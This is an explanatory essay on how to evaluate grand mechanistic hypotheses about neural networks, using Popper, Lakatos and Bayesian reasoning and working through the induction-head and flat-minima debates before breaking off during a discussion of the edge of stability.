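# How to judge big-picture hypotheses about what large neural networks are doing

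## What counts as a grand mechanistic hypothesis about a large model?

A grand mechanistic hypothesis is a claim that one kind of internal process or structure explains a wide range of what neural networks can do. One such claim is that networks store concepts as directions in a space, and another is that training amounts to a search for programs. People propose these hypotheses because nobody designs the inside of a neural network. Engineers write a training procedure that sets millions or billions of numbers, and researchers then have to work out how the resulting network can translate, write code or prove theorems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a model's internal computations, while researchers in deep learning theory study the training process mathematically. Both groups produce mostly narrow findings. Occasionally someone proposes a single idea to explain them all,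 and others have to decide whether to build on it.

### Networks, training and the terms for what is inside

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each with a weight. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the weights on their links, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is called the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. A layer of 1,000 units turns any input into a list of 1,000 activations, which is also a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space corresponds to a combination of units in fixed proportions.

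Training needs a score and a rule for improving it. The score is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, that means how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The rule is gradient descent, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write one step of it as

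$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Every weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and then the procedure repeats. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. The difficulty is that there are so many of them and they interact in complicated ways.

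The main thing to explain is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Many networks have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so they could in principle memorise it and fail on everything else, but mostly they don't. According to Simon and colleagues, networks generalise better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain, and much of the appeal of grand hypotheses comes from this gap.

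A feature is a property of the input that a trained network represents internally, such as "this text is French". Researchers also use the word for the neuron or direction that represents the property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* for keeping the two meanings separate, because which properties a model represents and what in the model represents them are different research questions. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, in the image classifier studied in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), units that respond to curves take input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, through weights arranged in the shape of a curve.

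Ablation means removing or disabling part of a model, its training or its data to see what changes. The obvious way to ablate a component of a trained model is to set its output to zero, but this can put later layers into a state that never occurred in training, and the damage is then weak evidence of what the component did. A common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over many inputs. This value is still plausible, but it carries no information about the particular input.

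### From a local claim to a grand one

A paper sometimes contains both kinds of claim. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues are unusually open about where one stops and the other starts in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They studied transformers, the layered design behind today's language models, in which components called attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another.

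Their local claim concerns a pair of attention heads in small models. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair raises the probability of "sat". The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position. The later one, the induction head, uses that information to find the position after the previous "cat" and copies the token there. The pair completes [A][B]…[A] with [B], whatever A and B are, so it works even on random strings of tokens. A claim like this names particular parts and a particular task. A researcher who understands a small circuit correctly can predict the effect of changing a given weight.

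The grand claim is that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the grand claim. To extend their small-model findings to large models, they needed an auxiliary assumption (an extra premise that links a general idea to a concrete test), namely that the mechanism stays the same as models grow.

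That assumption has not held up well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself (such as "give the antonym"), in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models above a billion weights, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example about as much as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. But Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights. So the local claim stands, while the grand one fails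 for what most people now mean by in-context learning but keeps some support on the measure its proposers used.

How grand a claim is depends on how much behaviour it is supposed to explain, not on the size of the model. Someone can make a local claim about one circuit in an enormous model, or test a grand hypothesis on a toy model. Grand claims go well beyond what local ones have explained. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing interpretability methods as limited to partial explanations of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make these models interesting.

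### What a grand hypothesis can be about

Grand hypotheses differ in their subject, and it helps to sort them by it:

- What representations consist of. Example: the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations.
- What procedure the trained model runs. Example: when a model learns from examples in its prompt, its layers are carrying out something like gradient descent on those examples.
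- What training searches for. Example: deep learning is a search for programs, with gradient descent doing the searching.

Each calls for its own sort of evidence. The linear representation hypothesis sends researchers to the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its strong version as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

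where h(x) is the model's activations on input x, each φ is the fixed direction for one concept, and each α gives how strongly that concept is present. If this is right, a researcher can read a concept off by measuring along its direction, and can change behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction. Both work for many concepts. There are also well-documented representations that do not fit, and the survey's verdict is that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and no universal law. The weaker version, that some concepts have such directions, is in good shape, but it is also much less grand.

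To test a claim about procedure, researchers have to intervene on the steps and see whether the output changes as the procedure requires. Looking at the activations is not enough. Claims about what training searches for are harder still to test, since the evidence lies in how whole training runs turn out. Some ideas fall into more than one category. The universality claim of Olah and colleagues, that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, is partly about representations and partly about where training tends to end up.

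Claims about representations may also lack a single right answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide them. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. On this view, we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and control for a given purpose. That seems right, though it doesn't make every division equally good, since only some will predict the effects of an intervention.

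### Marr's levels, and conflicts that are only apparent

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps.

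Marr's own example was a cash register. Arithmetic explains why the order of the items doesn't change the total, and the explanation holds whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models and note an advantage at the top level: people chose the training goal, so they know exactly what it is. Researchers can make predictions from the goal alone, without examining the model's internals. For example, a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, supported this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was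 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing.

Two hypotheses that seem to compete can be compatible if they describe a model at different levels. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists two accounts of in-context learning. In the first, transformers internally perform updates analogous to gradient descent. In the second, they perform Bayesian inference, weighing the possible tasks by how well each fits the examples in the prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) treats the gradient-descent account as a more specific algorithm compatible with the Bayesian view.

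Fitting a straight line to noisy points can be described both as Bayesian inference, which specifies the answer, and as gradient descent, which is a way of reaching it. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the slope has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Then the Bayesian best estimate of the slope is exactly the one that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large slopes. Gradient descent on that same quantity, run for long enough, arrives at the same estimate.

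Hypotheses cannot always be reconciled this way. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, warn that behaviour consistent with Bayes' rule does not show that the system applies Bayes' rule internally. If a proponent means that the layers store explicit probabilities for rival tasks and update them one example at a time, the claim becomes an algorithmic-level one, which may well conflict with gradient descent.

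Conflicts can also be resolved within the algorithmic level, when one description is more abstract than another. Researchers had found two different circuits in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Both circuits place the two numbers as points on a circle. The "clock" circuit adds their angles, while the "pizza" circuit averages the two points. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one scheme. Each neuron responds to a regularly spaced family of candidate answers, and several families with different spacings overlap most at the correct one. The scheme implies that the number of spacings a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock face, and their trained networks matched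 this. The two circuits are still different, and anyone editing one of these networks would need to know which circuit it had.

The dispute over induction heads and function-vector heads is different. Both sides made claims about which components do a particular job in the same models, and an ablation could show which side was right.

### Productive is not the same as true

A hypothesis is productive, whether or not it is true, if it leads to new predictions that experiments then confirm, tools that work, or better questions than people were asking before.

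Cell theory shows that a hypothesis can be partly false and still be useful. Olah and colleagues recall that Theodor Schwann made three claims in 1839. Two survive in modern biology: the cell is the basic unit of living things, and it is both a separate entity and a building block. The third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong, because new cells come from the division of existing ones. Schwann's theory as he stated it was therefore false, but biologists still built a science on it. The true claims arguably account for most of that success, but the false one was a definite answer to a good question, where new cells come from, and biologists could check it.

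By contrast, consider the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. It establishes what networks can represent, but it barely helps explain why trained networks generalise, because it applies equally to a network that generalises and to one that has memorised its data.

The linear representation hypothesis has been useful mostly for the tools it led to, such as probes that read a concept from a model's activations and steering methods that change behaviour by pushing activations along a direction. Barez and colleagues class it, along with superposition (the idea that layers store more features than they have dimensions), among hypotheses that have shaped the field's methods without being rigorously proven.

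Researchers have to judge such ideas early, because they must commit time and resources before the evidence arrives. By 2020, Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, but they still called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Yet the kind of work worth doing depended on whether universality held. If it did, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. If it mostly failed, they would do better to study a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic analysis uses compute and researchers' time, slows iteration, and risks misallocating resources. A laboratory choosing where to put a team therefore relies heavily on research taste, the learned judgement that guides which ideas people pursue or drop. Yin and Steinhardt's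 comparison came three years after the grand claim about induction heads, which had by then become the prevailing view.

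## Does such a hypothesis have to be falsifiable?

One clear merit of the grand claim about induction heads was that an ablation could provide evidence against it, and eventually one did. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it could be refuted, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the sun bends by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have measured a different amount. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save a child. An Adlerian could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.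 Because such a theory fits whatever people do, it can't be used to predict what they will do next.

A hypothesis about neural networks can easily have the same problem as Adler's theory. For example, no training run could count against the claim that networks work by "finding the structure in the data", because any network that generalises can be said to have found the structure, and any that fails can be said to have missed it.

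### Why a failed test rarely settles the matter

Nobody ever tests a theory by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, logic delivers only this:

$$\big((H \land A) \Rightarrow O\big) \ \text{ and } \ \neg O \quad \text{give} \quad \neg (H \land A)$$

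Something in the bundle is false, but it isn't necessarily H. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs.

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in another assumption behind the prediction, and astronomers have seen both. By the 1840s Uranus was clearly off the path that Newton's theory gave it. Urbain Le Verrier suspected an undiscovered planet and calculated where it would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Mercury was off its path too, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and this time the fault lay in Newton's theory. Looking for an unseen planet was sensible in both cases.

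Popper knew that scientists could protect a theory from contrary evidence, and he wanted them to agree beforehand on which observations would refute it. Applied strictly, though, his rule would have required astronomers to abandon Newton's theory of gravity over errors in Uranus's predicted orbit, which the discovery of Neptune later explained.

### Lakatos on repairs and Kuhn on young fields

In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories over time. A research programme has a hard core that its members have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. It also has a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts some fact that the old one did not, and empirically progressive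 if some of those new predictions come true. The proposal that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit was progressive in both senses, because astronomers then found Neptune. A similar proposal, that a planet called Vulcan was disturbing Mercury's orbit, was only theoretically progressive because no such planet was found. A programme degenerates when its changes only accommodate failed predictions without predicting anything new.

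Lakatos illustrated the danger with an invented astronomer who sees a planet stray from the path Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer proposes that a hidden planet is responsible, but a new telescope finds nothing. The astronomer then suggests that a cloud of dust hides it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable and every test fails, yet the astronomer never counts a failure against Newton's theory. Repairs to a hypothesis therefore have to be testable, and some of them have to succeed.

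Paul Feyerabend objected that this test has no time limit. If a degenerating programme can recover, its members can always argue for waiting a little longer. Lakatos accepted that it could be rational to stay with a losing programme, as long as its members kept an honest public record of its successes and failures. His test is therefore more useful for assessing how a programme is doing than for deciding when to abandon it.

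In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described how a field works before it has a shared paradigm, a body of achievements and methods that its members take as their model. In the study of light before Newton, each school started again from its own foundations and favoured its own observations. In a mature field, by contrast, a failed experiment usually counts against the experimenter. According to Williams and colleagues, people often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic". Deep learning theory has a similar problem, since researchers often disagree about how to measure what a hypothesis describes, and so can easily blame the measurement when a prediction fails.

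### Flat minima: the original case

According to the flat-minima hypothesis, networks generalise because training finds flat minima. The loss is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low point, called a minimum. A minimum is flat if moving the weights some distance from it raises the loss only a little.

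Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at the minimum, in any direction the weights could move. If the curvature in some direction is λ, moving the weights a small distance δ in that direction raises the loss by about ½λδ². A move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 when λ is 2, and by about 0.5 when λ is 100. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes this eigenvalue as a common working measure. Many researchers instead use a related measure, the largest rise in loss anywhere within a small neighbourhood of the minimum.

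*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the hypothesis's claim that flat minima generalise better from its claim that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes, which are the flat ones. The explanation needs both claims, but most of the debate has been about the first. In Lakatos's terms, the first claim is the hard core, and the choice of how to measure flatness belongs to the protective belt.

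The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, which argued from description length. Many of the weights at a flat minimum need only rough values, which take fewer bits to write down than the exact values a sharp minimum requires. A flat minimum therefore corresponds to a simpler network, which should be less prone to fitting the noise in its data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method that penalised the number of bits and tried it on a task so noisy that even a perfect classifier would get 9.27% of cases wrong. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained for flatness were at most 0.25 points above it. The networks were tiny, but the hypothesis had led to a new method that worked.

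Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the idea that flat minima do better on new data than sharp ones to explain a problem practitioners had noticed with large batches. A batch is the sample of data used to estimate the slope of the loss at each training step, and networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the data. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks did worse on test data by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and their minima were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp. Keskar and colleagues proposed that small batches give noisy estimates of the slope, and that this noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. They then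 tried switching from small batches to large ones partway through training. Networks switched early still ended up in sharp minima and did badly on test data, while those switched late ended up in flat minima and did well, as one would expect if the explanation were right.

An appendix to the same paper contains evidence against the idea that sharp minima explain the poor test accuracy of large-batch training. Keskar and colleagues added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the images to the training data of four networks. Large-batch training then came within about 1.5 points of small-batch training's test accuracy on two networks and did slightly better on the other two. Yet its minima were still sharp. One network scored 469 on the paper's sharpness measure, against about 9 for its small-batch counterpart in the main experiment. Keskar and colleagues concluded from this sharpness that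 the extra data had not fully solved the problem, but the problem was poor test accuracy, and the extra data had mostly fixed that.

A rival explanation soon followed in *Train longer, generalize better*, which, as its title suggests, attributed the gap to the length of training. One pass through 50,000 images takes about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of a tenth of the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports experiments in which the gap came from too few updates and disappeared once the researchers adjusted the number. This undercuts the claim that large-batch training gets stuck, but it doesn't contradict the hard core, since longer training might simply find flatter minima.

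### The rescaling argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made a mathematical objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A network with one hidden unit and two weights, u and v, is enough to show it. The network's output for input x is v·max(0, ux), and it is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1, using the loss ½(uv − 1)². Any positive u and v whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly, and the sharpness at such a point is u² + v².

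| u | v | Output for a positive input x | Sharpness | Loss after adding 0.1 to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 | 0.5 |

Both networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, yet one minimum is 50 times as sharp as the other. The same trick works in any network built from rectified linear units, a common type. Multiplying the weights coming into a layer by a positive number and dividing the weights going out by the same number changes the shape of the error surface around the minimum but not the network's output. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp. The definition in *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's longer paper, has the opposite problem, because it makes all minima in these networks equally flat. It measures the size of the connected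 region where the error stays roughly constant, and that region is infinite for every minimum.

So sharpness, measured in these ways, cannot be what makes a network generalise. It could still be a useful guide, because training might rarely arrive at lopsided solutions like (10, 0.1), and sharpness could then track generalisation among the networks people actually train. Dinh and colleagues themselves concluded that researchers needed to define flatness more carefully. Supporters of the hypothesis could therefore take Duhem's way out, blaming the measure and keeping the core idea.

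### Three repairs

The natural fix is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size, which is called adaptive sharpness. In the example, increasing both weights by 10% raises their product to 1.21 and the loss to about 0.022, whichever row one starts from. Keskar and colleagues had already used a rough version of this scaling.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks (a design for images), varying seven settings such as batch size and depth, and tested how well over 40 measures predicted the gap between training and test performance. They scored each measure with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. The best sharpness measure allowed for the size of the weights and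 scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. A version without that allowance scored 0.400, and the number of weights scored −0.175. The repair was therefore progressive at this point, because it did better than the older measure and many rivals.

The success was less consistent than the averages suggested. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same study, one setting at a time, and found that each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

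A bolder move was to train for flatness directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the usual goal of a low loss with a low loss throughout a neighbourhood:

$$\min_{w} \ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Here w is the list of weights, ε is a change to them and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. Keskar and colleagues had written down nearly the same formula and judged it too expensive to use. Foret and colleagues made it cheap with an approximation. At each step, their method

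1. computes the slope of the loss at the current weights;
2. moves a distance ρ uphill, to roughly the worst nearby point;
3. computes the slope there;
4. goes back and updates the original weights with that second slope.

This takes about twice the computation per step, so the ordinary networks were allowed to train for twice as long. The method still did better in nearly every comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it cut one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

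This is the programme's best result by Lakatos's standard, because the hypothesis implied that seeking flatness should help, and it did on many tasks. Anyone who had dropped the hypothesis in 2017 would have had less reason to try this. But the method's success is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. The neighbourhood has a fixed size, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to the quantity that the method minimises. And in an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues got worse results with a more exact version of the calculation. If flatness explained the whole benefit, one would expect the more exact version to do at least as well, so the method may well work partly for some other reason.

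The hardest test of the rescaling-proof measures came from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They set out two hypotheses. The strong one was that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation. The weak one was that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. Then they measured adaptive sharpness in larger and newer models:

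- In 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative. On one version of the measure, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
- In 72 versions of the image model CLIP, sharpness did not pick out the most accurate. On unusual images such as sketches, flatter models did worse.
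- In 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never rose above 0.04, even on a set of tricky sentences where error rates ran from 45% to 95%.

Neither hypothesis held in any of these settings. To check whether the newer designs or bigger datasets were the cause, Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalised better. The pattern did not hold between networks trained with different augmentation, and it was weak or reversed for the transformers. Sharpness instead correlated with the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Larger steps gave flatter minima, but they improve generalisation in some setups and worsen it in others. That would explain why earlier studies found a correlation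 between flatness and generalisation, and why it did not hold more widely.

Adaptive sharpness was theoretically progressive because it led to new predictions about models nobody had yet checked. Those predictions failed, much like the prediction that astronomers would find the planet Vulcan.

A defender could also say that the right measure of sharpness depends on the dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this in a simple model that they could solve exactly. In that model, average sharpness suits problems where only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness suits problems where many matter about equally. This repair would be a real advance if researchers could work out the right measure from the data beforehand. They can do so in the simple model, but Andriushchenko and colleagues think it extremely challenging for image transformers on realistic data. Until someone manages it,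 the repair only protects the hypothesis from failed tests, because any bad correlation can be blamed on the wrong choice of measure.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing new measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces one based on the whole spectrum of curvatures. It points out that a useful measure must not change under rescaling, but that this is not enough, since many measures meet that condition and differ in how well they predict. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) continues the search. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), the theorems that directly bound the error of flat minima cover only a few specific settings, such as two-layer networks, and some flatness-based bounds still change under rescaling. In Lakatos's sense, a new measure is progress only if it correctly ranks models that played no part in its design, rather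 than merely fitting the results that discredited its predecessor.

The most interesting recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from an intervention. In *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not* (2025), Han, Adilova and colleagues studied grokking, a sudden jump in performance on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) summarises the results. Relative flatness, another measure designed with rescaling in mind, consistently predicted the jump. When the researchers steered training away from flat solutions, generalisation came much later. Steering it away from neural collapse, a tendency for examples of one class to bunch together inside the network, caused no such delay. This is better evidence than a correlation across finished models, and it is a progressive step for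 the hypothesis. However, a delay does not show that flatness is necessary, and grokking is an unusual way for a network to learn.

The general claim that networks generalise because training finds flat minima therefore looks weak, though narrower claims about particular designs and training setups have some support. The research programme also gave practitioners a training method and drew attention to sharpness, which turned out to matter for other reasons. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability, a regularity in how sharpness behaves during training, among the field's simple empirical laws.

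### What to ask of a young hypothesis

Lakatos thought critics should be lenient with a new research programme because it may take decades to start making successful predictions. The flat minima hypothesis was proposed in 1994, when nobody could have measured the sharpness of 56 image transformers. Requiring a decisive test at the outset would have ruled it out, along with most other worthwhile ideas about neural networks.

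It is reasonable to ask for less than that, namely that proponents state what would count against their idea, specifically enough for someone else to check. This takes little effort, and they can do it when they first propose the idea. Keskar and colleagues could have said in 2016 that if large-batch networks caught up on test accuracy while their minima stayed sharp, flatness was probably not what separated good networks from bad. That statement would have greatly changed how readers understood the paper's own appendix. Andriushchenko and colleagues did write such a statement, in their strong and weak hypotheses, but they were testing the idea 29 years after it was first proposed.

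A statement like this doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because proponents can still blame an auxiliary assumption for a bad result, and sometimes they will be right. But everyone can then see which assumption they changed, and ask what the new version predicts that the old one did not. Some very broad ideas come without any such statement, and supporters of the free energy principle in neuroscience say openly that no experiment could refute it. Proponents of flat minima today might propose to choose one rescaling-proof measure of flatness, train fifty new transformers on the same data, and compare the flattest ten with the rest. They would accept that flatness is not the reason transformers generalise if those ten did no better on test data.

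## What makes a prediction distinctive?

Suppose someone trained those fifty transformers and the flattest ten did better on new data. How strongly this supports the flat-minima hypothesis depends on what else could have produced the same result. Larger training steps lead to flatter minima, and in some setups they also improve accuracy. The flattest ten might therefore have done better even if flatness made no difference.

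Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Write H for the hypothesis, R for its rivals taken together and E for the observation. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}$$

The fraction just after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if a rival is true.

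Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% probability at the start, and E has a 90% probability if the hypothesis is true. In 1,000 such cases, the hypothesis would be true in 100, and E would occur in 90 of those. If E has an 80% probability under the rival hypotheses, it also occurs in 720 of the other 900 cases, so the hypothesis is true in 90 of the 810 cases where E occurs, or about 11%. If E has only a 10% probability under the rivals, it occurs in 90 of the other 900 cases, so the hypothesis is true in 90 of 180, or 50%.

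| Probability of E under the rivals | Likelihood ratio | Belief if E occurs | Belief if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 1% |

The hypothesis made the same prediction in both rows, and only the rivals changed. A prediction is distinctive if the hypothesis makes it and its serious rivals do not. Such a prediction supports the hypothesis more if it comes true and counts against it more if it fails.

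Real hypotheses don't come with numbers like these, and there may be rivals nobody has thought of yet. The exercise is still useful because it makes proponents write down what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

### Precise predictions, and tests that exclude

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1978 that a successful risky prediction supports a theory more than a successful safe one. He imagined a theory of climate. Nobody would be impressed if it predicted rain sometime in April, or more rain in April than in May, but people would start to take it seriously if it correctly named the seven days in April when it would rain.

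A claim that one quantity is larger than another has roughly an even chance of coming true by luck. The likelihood ratio then can't be much above 2, so a correct prediction raises the probability of a hypothesis that started at 10% to about 18% at most. If the theory instead predicts a number, and luck would bring the measurement that close only one time in twenty, the ratio can reach 20 and the probability can rise to 69%. Much of the evidence for grand mechanistic hypotheses is of the weaker kind, in which some quantity goes up as models get bigger or better. Large models differ from small ones in so many ways that many quantities go up.

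*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) recommends that researchers list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. It also recommends asking what experiment could disprove a given theory and which hypothesis a given experiment disproves. An experiment on neural networks can take months and disprove nothing if every hypothesis under discussion allowed for the result.

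Critics have objected that Platt idealised the fields he held up as models, and because of Duhem's problem, one experiment seldom rules out a hypothesis. But his method is still useful as advice to look for outcomes that the hypotheses predict differently.

### When a known result still counts

Retrodiction, which philosophers usually call accommodation, means explaining a result that people already knew when they formed the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

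The usual reason for giving more weight to a prediction made before the result is that someone who already knows the result can try versions of an idea until one fits. Bayes' rule has no term for dates, but this search changes the likelihood ratio. If each version of a worthless idea has a 5% chance of fitting, someone who tries twenty independent versions has a 64% chance of finding one that fits. The likelihood ratio for that fit is then at most about 1.6, compared with up to 20 for a single version fixed in advance.

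Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, lists three things philosophers have meant by a novel prediction: nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared, nobody built the theory to fit the fact, or no other theory explains the fact. The first seems the least important in itself, because it matters mainly as a sign that nobody built the theory to fit the fact.

General relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit was a retrodiction, and it was strong evidence for the theory. Astronomers had long known that the orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived that figure from his theory, which contained nothing he could adjust to fit it. According to *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, even predictivists largely agree that accommodated evidence gives some support. A retrodiction gives strong support when the result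 follows from the core idea without special adjustment and rivals cannot explain it as well.

### The edge of stability

Deep learning has at least one prediction that would have satisfied Meehl. It describes how sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, changes during training.

Take a loss with a single weight x and a constant curvature a, so that L(x) = ½ax². Its slope is ax, and one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

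$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1 - \eta a)\,x_t$$

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. x approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 2/η. With a step size η of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature a of 150, the factor is −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum at every step but lands half as far away. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. With many weights, the same condition applies separately along each principal direction of curvature, so the sharpest direction is the first to become unstable.

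A real network's loss is roughly quadratic close to any point, so the textbook explanation of why training works was that sharpness stays below 2/η, where every step lowers the loss. Under that explanation, sharpness could settle anywhere below 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured how sharpness changes during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training data at every step, and began with a small network and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Sharpness kept rising, a tendency they called progressive sharpening, and with a step size of 0.01 it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the quadratic calculation implies. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. But sharpness stayed at 200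 or just above it, and the loss kept falling in the long run while going up and down from step to step.

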